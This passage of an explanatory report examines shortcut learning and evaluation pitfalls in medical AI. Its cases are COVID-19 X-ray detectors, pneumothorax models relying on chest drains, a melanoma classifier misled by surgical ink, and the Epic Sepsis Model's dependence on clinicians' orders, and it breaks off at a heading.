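The second hospital may have different scanners, markers and patients, yet the AUROC drops by only 0.05, so a developer would probably count this as a success. At the walk-in clinic, where everyone can stand, the same model misses every case. A developer who suspects that the model relies on the projection can test it at a hospital where projection has no link to the disease, but if the signal is unknown, the developer can only choose a suitable hospital by luck.

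A shortcut is shared between hospitals only if the network can recognise the signal at the new hospital and the signal is linked to the disease in the same direction there. DeGrave and colleagues tested the first condition for sex and projection by training networks to predict them, and these networks had AUROCs of at least 0.949 on both internal and external films. The second condition did not hold for projection in their data. Front-to-back films made up 26% of GitHub-COVID and 40% of the NIH collection, but 58% of the Valencia positives and 5% of the Valencia negatives, so a network that had learned the link from one dataset would have been misled in the other.

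A model's score on external data depends on real signs of disease, shortcuts that still help, and shortcuts that now hurt. This complicates the researchers' conclusion that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Shortcuts that still help would make the true share smaller than the external score suggests, and shortcuts that now hurt would make it larger. The researchers did not measure either effect.

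The equipment at the new hospital also matters. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on 300 films from one model of Fujifilm machine at a Spanish hospital. On the same model of machine at a second hospital, its AUROC was 0.098 lower than at the first. On a Carestream machine at the second hospital it was 0.189 lower, and on a General Electric machine, which converts X-ray exposure into brightness differently, it fell to chance. Someone who validated the classifier only on the second hospital's Fujifilm films would have missed the larger drops on the other machines.

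Half the X-rays from each machine were positive, so a model could not have used the machine as a shortcut to the label. A model can therefore fail on X-rays from elsewhere simply because they look different, so the marker and shoulder edits are better evidence of reliance than the drop in AUROC.

### Detectors trained on cropped lungs

Developers can crop out markers and borders, but these are not the only problem. Ben Ahmed and colleagues tried cropping, using a network to locate the lungs in each film and keeping only a rectangle around them. They also replaced the healthy or paediatric films used in earlier studies with films of other pneumonias, and avoided images copied from publications.

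One model, trained on COVID-19 films from Germany and pneumonia films from the NIH, had an AUROC of 1.00 on new films from those sources and 0.38 on films from other sources. The second figure is worse than chance, so the model had probably learned something about the sources that was associated with the opposite diagnosis elsewhere. When the COVID-19 and pneumonia films used for training both came from the Valencia region, the figures were 0.96 and 0.63.

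Cropping an X-ray to a rectangle still leaves the heart, the ribs and the image's overall contrast and noise. The researchers suggest that a hospital might use a particular machine only in its COVID-19 ward, and a network could learn to recognise that machine from any part of the image. They had too few sources to determine how much of the failure came from such signals and how much from undocumented image processing.

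The perfect internal score should have been a warning, because radiologists do not routinely diagnose COVID-19 from a chest X-ray alone. The researchers thought it unlikely that any program could distinguish it perfectly from other pneumonias by how the lungs look.

They also tried to fix the model by training it further on 80 COVID-19 X-rays from Valencia and 80 pneumonia X-rays from Stanford. It then did better on X-rays from both places. But each place had again supplied only one class, so the model may have learned to recognise two more sources. Maps of the image areas that influenced its predictions were inconclusive, and the researchers say they could not tell whether it still used shortcuts.

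### How many published models were fit for use

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed the models published between January and early October 2020 that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. Their search found 2,212 studies, of which 415 passed an initial screening and 62 passed a further quality check. They judged that none of the models in those 62 studies had potential clinical use.

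Most of the studies that failed the quality check failed because they omitted details needed to reproduce the work. Of the 62 that remained, 55 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, such as the choice of patients or the analysis, and the risk in the other seven was unclear. Only 13 reported external validation, and one of those inadvertently tested its model on data also used for training. This can happen when someone combines several public collections and releases the result under a new name. Sixteen studies used X-rays of young children as negative cases, and most of these studies did not mention the patients' ages.

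The review shows that the conditions for shortcuts were common and that most developers had not run even the basic external test. It doesn't show how many models relied on a shortcut, because it did not test them. Some models had other faults, such as too few patients.

### Whether these models harmed patients

Harm from these detectors has been inferred but not documented. DeGrave and colleagues measured errors on stored X-rays, and neither they nor Roberts and colleagues describe a patient harmed by a detector. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the models as an incident, but one of its two reports on them is an extract from the review by Roberts and colleagues.

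DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals were wary of liability. He also said complete information about deployment was unavailable. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

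## Chest drains and surgical ink mistaken for signs of disease

The COVID-19 and pneumonia detectors picked up signals from where the X-ray was taken. Other signals come from the care a patient has already received. When doctors find a *pneumothorax*, a lung that has collapsed because air leaked into the space around it, they often insert a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube shows up on every X-ray taken while it is in place. Similarly, a doctor may mark a worrying mole with surgical ink before it is photographed. In both cases, a clinician has already made the judgement that the model is supposed to make, and the image contains a trace of it. Clinicians' orders leave similar traces in patient records.

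Unlike a hospital tag, a chest drain is good evidence that the patient has had a collapsed lung. It is still a spurious signal for a detector, because a detector is most useful before the patient has been treated, when there is no drain to see. If a hospital only wanted to count its past cases, the drain would be fair evidence.

Training labels usually don't record this distinction. The labels in the NIH collection, for example, came from radiologists' reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some of the positive labels belong to images taken after treatment. Training on these labels rewards a network equally for recognising a chest drain or a collapsed lung.

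### A detector that did better on treated patients

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a DenseNet-121 that Zech had trained on the NIH films. They used *error auditing*, which means looking for patterns in a model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed examples of the model's false alarms and missed cases, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were on films without a drain. The radiologist then recorded which collapsed-lung films in the test set showed a drain, and the team measured the model's performance separately on those with and without one.

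| Pneumothorax films | AUROC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

The last column uses a very lenient threshold, at which the model flagged half of the films without a pneumothorax. Even so, it missed 15% of the collapsed lungs without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one. A hospital would probably want far fewer false alarms, but the stricter threshold this requires can only increase the number of missed cases.

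The model matters most for patients without a drain. An untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, whereas a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is being treated, so an alert adds little. If a hospital used the model to flag urgent X-rays before a doctor had seen them, most of the patients with a collapsed lung it needed to find would have no drain. The AUROC of 0.77 for patients without drains would then be a better guide to the model's performance than the overall 0.87.

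External validation could easily miss this shortcut, because doctors at other hospitals insert drains too. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same pattern in the NIH films and in CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The correlation depends on whether a patient has been treated yet, so it can break without any change of hospital or scanner.

### How the average hides the untreated patients

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem *hidden stratification*. It occurs when a single label covers several kinds of case, nobody has recorded which kind each case is, and the model does badly on one kind. An overall score weights each kind by its share of the test set, regardless of how dangerous a missed case would be.

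For the AUROC, this weighting is exact if the test compares every group of diseased films with the same healthy films. The overall figure is then

AUROC = w × AUROC with a drain + (1 − w) × AUROC without a drain,

where *w* is the share of diseased films with a drain. If *w* is 0.9, a model with an AUROC of 0.94 on treated patients and 0.77 on untreated ones scores 0.92 overall. A developer could therefore raise the score by adding more follow-up films to the test set, without changing the model at all.

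The published figures do not quite fit this formula. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothorax films had a drain, which would give an overall AUROC of about 0.91. An overall AUROC of 0.87 would mean that about 59% had a drain, if the healthy films were the same for both groups. A later count for the NIH collection's standard test set found drains on 1,692 of 2,665 pneumothorax films, or 63%. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the two groups doesn't depend on it.

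A model can also fail on a subgroup for reasons unrelated to drains. The same team re-examined the Adelaide hip-fracture detector, which had done well in Badgeley and colleagues' matched test. The detector found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 fractures through the neck of the thigh bone. Doctors are more likely to need help with subtle fractures.

Labels for the test films are enough to find such a subgroup, without relabelling the training data, but someone has to decide what to label. A list of important subgroups drawn up in advance, like a list of known signals, can miss those nobody thought to include. Error auditing doesn't need a list, and here it uncovered a signal that didn't show in the overall score. But the auditor has to notice the pattern, which is easier with a tube present in most of the diseased films than with something rare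 or faint. The team also had some success with an automated search that grouped the films by how the network represented them.

### Whether the model relied on the drain

A performance gap between two subgroups doesn't prove that the model relied on the feature that distinguishes them. Radiologists commonly miss small untreated pneumothoraces because they are subtle, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that this subtlety may have widened the gap between patients with and without chest drains. A model that ignored drains could still do worse on the patients without them.

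Having few training examples of a subgroup can also lower a model's accuracy on it, even without a spurious signal. In an experiment with everyday pictures, the team removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data of a classifier trained to recognise marine mammals. Its accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on marine mammals overall and by 14 on dolphins.

Films without a pneumothorax offer a better test, because differences in how visible the pneumothorax is can't affect the result. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) compared a model's predicted probability of pneumothorax on films with and without drains. The probability was consistently higher with a drain, in both X-ray collections, in men and women, and whether or not the film was labelled as showing a pneumothorax. This is much harder to explain without reliance on the drain, but it isn't conclusive, because patients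 with drains may have other visible abnormalities, including remaining air that the label missed. Editing the drain itself, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the left-right markers, would be a more direct test.

*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercially available chest X-ray model on several subgroups, including patients with a drain. The model's AUROC for a simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and no subgroup did worse than the full test set by the 0.05 that the researchers, who included Oakden-Rayner, regarded as clinically significant. The result comes from one product, and the software company harrison.ai presents it on its website as evidence, but it does suggest that developers can avoid a large performance gap.

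### Vision-language models and a misleadingly small gap

Many newer medical models learn from images and text together. In *contrastive language-image pre-training* (CLIP), an image network and a text network learn to produce similar sets of numbers for an X-ray and a matching description. The model can then classify an X-ray by comparing it with phrases that describe a disease, without further training on labelled X-rays.

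*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sourget and colleagues in which six CLIP-based models did better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without.

Pedersen and colleagues then studied one of the six, MedCLIP, further. They left its image network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the network's output to detect pneumothorax in the NIH films. The AUROC was 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for films without. This gap of 0.028 is far smaller than the 0.17 found in 2020, but the two gaps may not measure the same thing.

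The difficulty lies in the choice of healthy films. Suppose a model detects only drains, and its test set contains 100 films with a pneumothorax, 80 of them with a drain, and 1,000 films without a pneumothorax, 100 of them with a drain. Its AUROC depends heavily on which films go into the comparison:

| Pneumothorax films | Compared with all 1,000 other films | Compared only with other films of the same drain status |
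|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Without a drain | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Gap | 0.50 | 0.00 |

This model relies entirely on drains in both columns, but the gap disappears in the last column because every film in a comparison has the same drain status, so the model cannot distinguish between them.

Pedersen and colleagues list their healthy test films by drain status too, and their results suggest that they split these films between the two groups accordingly. If both groups had shared the same healthy films, the overall AUROC would have been about 0.830, but they report 0.839. The small gap between the groups is therefore weak evidence that MedCLIP relies on drains less than the older network did.

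The drain labels add further uncertainty. People without medical training marked the drains on the pneumothorax films by hand, but the labels for the other films came from a network trained on those markings. That network labelled 10,494 of the 22,931 test films without a pneumothorax as having a drain. The researchers inspected five images and found that three labelled as having no drain did show one. Five images are too few to estimate the error rate, but such errors mix films with and without drains, which tends to make any real difference between the two groups look smaller.

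### Looking for the drain inside the network

Pedersen and colleagues also tried to find out where in the network a signal begins to influence the prediction. The early layers of an image network respond to simple patterns such as texture, and later layers combine these into larger structures. The team used a method from *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025), which attaches a *probe* to each of several layers. A probe is a very small classifier that averages a layer's output over the image and predicts the disease from a weighted sum of these averages. It shows how well a simple rule could diagnose the disease from the information available in that layer.

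For each probe, the researchers measure confidence as the average of

|f(x) − 0.5|,

where f(x) is the probability of disease that the probe gives to film *x*. A value of 0 means that the probe is undecided about every film, and 0.5 means that it is certain about every film. Shortcuts tend to make models overconfident, so a jump in confidence at some depth may mark the point where the network has extracted the signal.

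Boland and colleagues trained one network on ordinary pneumothorax films and others on the same films with an artificial signal added to every diseased one. When the signal was faint noise spread over the whole image, the network trained on it was much more confident in its earliest layers than the ordinary network. When the signal was a small square, representing a tag or a treatment device, most of the extra confidence appeared in later layers. The researchers think noise is easier to recognise because it consists of simple local patterns.

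When every diseased training film had an artificial square in the same place, the network detected every pneumothorax in the test films with a square and none in the films without one. When the researchers weakened the link to 75%, sensitivity still differed by 39 percentage points between films with and without a square, compared with 2 points for the network trained on ordinary films.

Boland and colleagues reduced the largest difference to 8 points by having a second network, trained on a small set of films without squares, guide the first. Their method doesn't require anyone to label the signal throughout the main training data, but whoever selects the small set has to know what to leave out, which is hard when the signal is unknown.

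Pedersen and colleagues attached 16 probes to MedCLIP at successive depths and one at the end. Confidence on the drain task stayed low through the network's first 13 blocks, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for films with a pneumothorax and to less than 0.25 for films without one. Among the films without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. The researchers read this as a sign that the network recognises drains in its later layers, as Boland's networks did with squares.

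The evidence for that reading is fairly weak. A collapsed lung is itself a complicated sign in one part of the image, so a network that detects the collapse rather than the drain might also become confident only in the later layers. Boland and colleagues could compare each network with one trained on clean data, but they had no drain-free version of MedCLIP. The confidence measure also ignores direction, since probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 both count as 0.2. We therefore can't tell from higher confidence on healthy films with drains whether the drains pushed the predictions towards disease or away from it. The probabilities compared in *Slicing Through Bias* do have a direction, so they are more informative on this point.

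Pedersen and colleagues also looked for scanner signals, using a Spanish collection with films from two manufacturers' machines. For pneumothorax, confidence jumped at the third block, as it would for a signal spread over the whole image. But one manufacturer's test films included only four cases of pneumothorax, and its films also had a letter "R" in the corner, which a network could use instead of the machine's noise. The researchers could not tell which kind of signal it was. They also warned that their curves depend strongly on the number of diseased films and that they studied only one model.

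### Ink around moles

Reliance on chest drains makes untreated patients look healthier than they are, while surgical ink can make a harmless mole look dangerous. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested the effect of ink on Moleanalyzer pro, a melanoma classifier from the German company FotoFinder that already had market approval. The classifier had learned from more than 120,000 *dermoscopic* images, magnified photographs of the skin.

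The team used 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. It gave the classifier three images of each: one without ink, one with ink, and one cropped to remove the lesion's surroundings.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

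Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The lesions were the same in each set, so the marked ones cannot simply have been harder to judge. Harder cases were a possible explanation for the difference between patients with and without drains. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training data and that the classifier therefore learned to associate it with cancer.

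The AUROC fell from 0.969 to 0.922, much less than the specificity did. Every lesion in the second set had ink, which raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike and so preserved much of their ranking. The specificity fell more because the alarm threshold was unchanged and many moles now exceeded it. In a clinic where only some lesions have ink, the ranking would also get worse, because a marked mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma. A developer who tested only marked images and looked only at the AUROC might not think the ink worth investigating.

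A doctor would find this error hard to spot. She marks a mole because it worries her, and the classifier then gives it a high score partly because of her mark. If she takes the score as confirmation, she counts her own suspicion twice, like the radiologist who already knew about the fall. The likely result is an unnecessary operation. The classifier found 22 of the 23 melanomas when they were unmarked, but 23 cancers are too few to rule out a modest loss of sensitivity.

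Cropping worked far better here than it did for the COVID-19 detectors, because the ink lay outside the lesion, while traces of the X-ray's source appeared throughout the image. The cropped images even produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked images. Cropping may have removed something else in the surrounding skin that misled the classifier, or it may have helped by making the lesion appear larger. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

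Cropping can also remove useful evidence. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, which describes a different network, notes that tightly framed images made it hard to judge sun damage and other pigmented spots nearby. It also suggests that doctors may outline thicker melanomas in ink more often because these look more suspicious. A network could then use ink as a shortcut even in a dataset that contains only cancers.

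Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping ink out of images intended for such a classifier. This takes little effort and is probably effective, but it depends on every clinic knowing about the problem, and the recommendation came from a study of a product that doctors could already buy.

### What is known about the product since

In a more recent Heidelberg study, *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues tested the same product on 2,744 images of 385 lesions. They photographed each lesion repeatedly at different zoom levels and rotations. On the first image of each lesion, the classifier had a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 87.8%. Its classification of the same lesion changed between images 7.5% of the time.

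That figure helps in judging the ink result. The rise from 17 to 58 false alarms means that ink changed the software's classification of at least 41 of the 107 moles, or 38%. Ordinary variation between photographs is unlikely to explain so many changes, nearly all of which would have had to go in the same direction. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different lesions and possibly different versions of the software. Zimmermann and colleagues did not vary the ink, so their results do not show whether ink still affects the current version.

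FotoFinder now offers a heat map that colours the areas of the lesion that contributed most to the score. According to FotoFinder's product page, *Moleanalyzer pro*, the map helps users understand whether artifacts may have influenced the result. The heat map is available only in the online version, but FotoFinder's *Moleanalyzer pro Original user manual* (2024) also lists an offline AI score. A doctor who uses the offline score therefore has to consider the possible effect of surgical ink without a heat map.

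## A sepsis alert deployed before it was independently validated

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. It comes with Epic Systems' electronic record system for hospitals. Neither version is a deep network. Version 1 is a *penalised logistic regression*, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, with a penalty during training that discourages large weights. Version 2 is a *gradient-boosted tree* model, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model's history is still relevant to deep learning because version 1 reached hundreds of hospitals before outsiders had tested it properly, and the faults they then found lay mainly in the data and the checking rather than in the type of model.

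One input to version 1 was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Like a chest drain or ink around a mole, antibiotics show that a clinician has already reacted to the patient's condition.

### The first independent tests

Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It released the model in 2018. The software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

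*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Doctors had often acted already, so of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged just 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began.

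Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms. But it would also miss more patients and could not improve the AUROC.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had also defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis during the stay, but not when it began, so an evaluation that uses only these codes can count a high score as a success even if it came after treatment had started.

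Results elsewhere were similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's reported range. The evidence is less broad than 11 sites might suggest, because nine of the results came from one study and the other two came from Michigan. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

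Hospitals kept adopting version 1 after these problems became public. Harris Health in Houston started using it in December 2022, about a year and a half after the Michigan study and a month after Epic released version 2. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 encounters that began in Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023 in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. An alert came within the six hours before sepsis in only 14.7% of the cases they counted. Over the whole stay, 2,253 patients had both sepsis and an alert, but for half of them the alert came after sepsis had begun.

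### How an alert can be right and useless

A doctor who suspects a serious infection often orders antibiotics before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The order therefore predicts sepsis well, but it adds nothing to what the doctor already knows.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 will develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics early for 40 of the 50, and for 95 of the other 950 because of lesser infections. A model that flags every patient with an antibiotic order has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85. But all 135 patients it flags are already on antibiotics, and it misses the ten patients with sepsis whose doctors had not ordered them. Before any doctor orders antibiotics, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC is 0.50.

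As with the chest drain, whether such an order is a spurious signal depends on the model's purpose. It would be fair evidence for deciding which patients already on antibiotics needed closer monitoring, but it is spurious for an early warning.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) use the term *label leakage*, which avoids this argument and means that information about the answer has entered the inputs. This can happen with sepsis because a common research definition, Sepsis-3, counts a patient as a case only if clinicians ordered both a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and antibiotics, so part of the label records what clinicians did.

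The antibiotic input was a named variable in a model with one weight per input, so it was not an unknown signal in the way that a faint blur in an X-ray is. Outsiders didn't know how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had acted. Removing antibiotics from the inputs would not necessarily stop the model from relying on doctors' suspicion of sepsis, since a blood test that they order mainly when they suspect it also reveals that suspicion.

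### Keeping only the predictions made before treatment

Kamran and colleagues designed a test for this and applied it to version 1, using 77,582 stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%).

They determined when each of these patients met the criteria for sepsis, using definitions from two US government health agencies. They then looked up when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a measurement of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of severely ill patients. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

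Next, they took the highest score from each stay up to a chosen cut-off time. This imitates the alert, which warns staff the first time the score reaches the threshold. They then compared these scores between patients with and without sepsis, and repeated the calculation with an earlier cut-off.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
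| Only those before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model on the same patients can therefore look very good or worthless, depending on which scores the evaluator counts. In the last row, 5% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, about the same as in a random sample of stays.

The researchers also applied the cut-off for one type of order at a time. The AUROC fell most when the cut-off was the blood culture order (0.53) and least when it was the fluid order (0.61). Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this fits the idea that the model's scores reflected their suspicion.

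But an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. Clinicians had placed a median of 22 orders by the time of the first sepsis-related order, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so much of that drop probably reflects the difficulty of predicting sepsis earlier. The remaining 0.06 roughly indicates how much Epic's model depended on clinicians' actions.

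The method may also exaggerate the fall, because it uses each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. A longer period produces more scores and so tends to produce a higher maximum, which could help explain an AUROC below chance.

A more direct test of reliance would be to delete the antibiotic order from a patient's record and recalculate the score, much as D'Amour and colleagues did with blood tests in their kidney model. Epic could have done this easily. But a hospital can run the before-treatment test without the model's formula, because that test needs only stored scores and order times. It also doesn't require anyone to know which inputs reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, although someone has to decide which orders reveal it.

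Even a prediction made before the formal onset of sepsis may come too late to help. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

### Version 2 at four health systems

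Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters to do so. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained it. They counted scores up to the time the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, then repeated the analysis with scores only up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

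| Health system | AUROC before the sepsis criteria | AUROC before the first order | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis, at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

The drop before the first order is small, which suggests that version 2 depends much less on clinicians' suspicions. But the new model doesn't account for the whole rise from the pooled 0.65. Version 1 had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on these same patients, probably because the sample included many emergency visits by people clearly not at risk of sepsis. Comparing the two versions within each health system is fairer, and version 2 did better at all four.

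The results have other limits. Epic advises against using the score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The Sepsis-3 definition also leaves out patients with sepsis whom clinicians never treated, although a warning might have helped them most.

Staff at all four systems were also seeing version 2's alerts during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, so they think the effect was small. They would have preferred to test both versions without showing anyone the scores, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care and could not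 turn them off.

### Silent trials and a conflicting result

In a test of that kind, called a *silent trial*, the model runs on current patients and the hospital records its scores without showing them to clinicians, so the alerts can't influence treatment or the labels. Patel and colleagues recommend a silent trial as the minimum before clinical use. However, the inputs still include clinicians' orders, so a model that relies on those orders as signs of suspected sepsis can still perform well unless the hospital also discards the scores produced after clinicians acted.

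In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) retrained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, and ran it silently on 198,494 later ones. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. The AUROC did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order.

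At the same time, the *area under the precision-recall curve* rose from 0.24 to 0.38 with the lactate cut-off. This measure summarises, over all thresholds, what share of the flagged patients have the disease at each level of sensitivity. If the model had simply lost a signal it relied on, both measures should have fallen.

Dutta and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they note that the second measure, unlike the AUROC, depends on how common sepsis is. For example, if a model has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 16% of the patients it flags have sepsis when 3% of all patients do, and about 51% when 15% of all patients do.

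A likely explanation is that the lactate cut-off changed which patients were compared. If the analysis kept only patients who had a lactate order at some point, it dropped many healthier people. Sepsis would then be more common among those who remained, which raises the area under the precision-recall curve. The remaining patients without sepsis would also be sicker and harder to distinguish from those with it, which lowers the AUROC. The study's subgroups show this pattern even without a cut-off. Among emergency patients in the most urgent category, 18.2% had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.74 and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.34.

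The fall to 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that version 2 relies on lactate orders, but it cannot be dismissed. Lactate was the first of the four orders in 47.1% of the sepsis cases in Kamran and colleagues' study, so a lactate order may be the earliest sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance before clinicians recognised sepsis was not significantly worse under any definition, which is hard to reconcile with their lactate figure. In the other 2026 study, a lactate cut-off lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02 at the four systems.

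*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), describes a silent trial of version 2 at Tufts Medicine in Boston. They tested it without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalisations. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they used only the highest score from each hospitalisation, but 0.62 when they judged scores throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By that stricter standard, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

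Using one score per hospitalisation overstates the model's performance because it ignores false alerts early in the stay of a patient who develops sepsis days later. Patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to flag them wrongly. Local retraining may help, since Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon, though the two teams calculated AUROC differently.

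### Continued use and what is known about harm

Many healthcare organisations kept using version 1 after version 2 became available. Dutta and colleagues report that 125 organisations used version 1 in May 2025 and 78 used version 2. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1, according to the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. All these figures come from Epic.

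None of these studies shows that the model harmed a patient. Kamran and colleagues note that false alarms might lead doctors to give unnecessary antibiotics, draw attention away from sicker patients, or cause staff to ignore alerts. A low score might also falsely reassure a doctor. These risks are plausible, but Ostermayer and colleagues could not assess clinical outcomes, and neither 2026 evaluation of retrained models was designed to measure them.

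The evidence of benefit is weak too. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert that used the model. That study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if no additional patient survived. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner when the hospital used the model.

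## Whether clinicians notice that a model is biased

Epic's sepsis alert only advises hospital staff, who can ignore it. If clinicians reliably recognised bad advice, a model that relied on a spurious signal would do little harm, and searching for the signal before release would matter less. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. They gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models and measured how often they still diagnosed patients correctly.

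### Biased advice on respiratory failure

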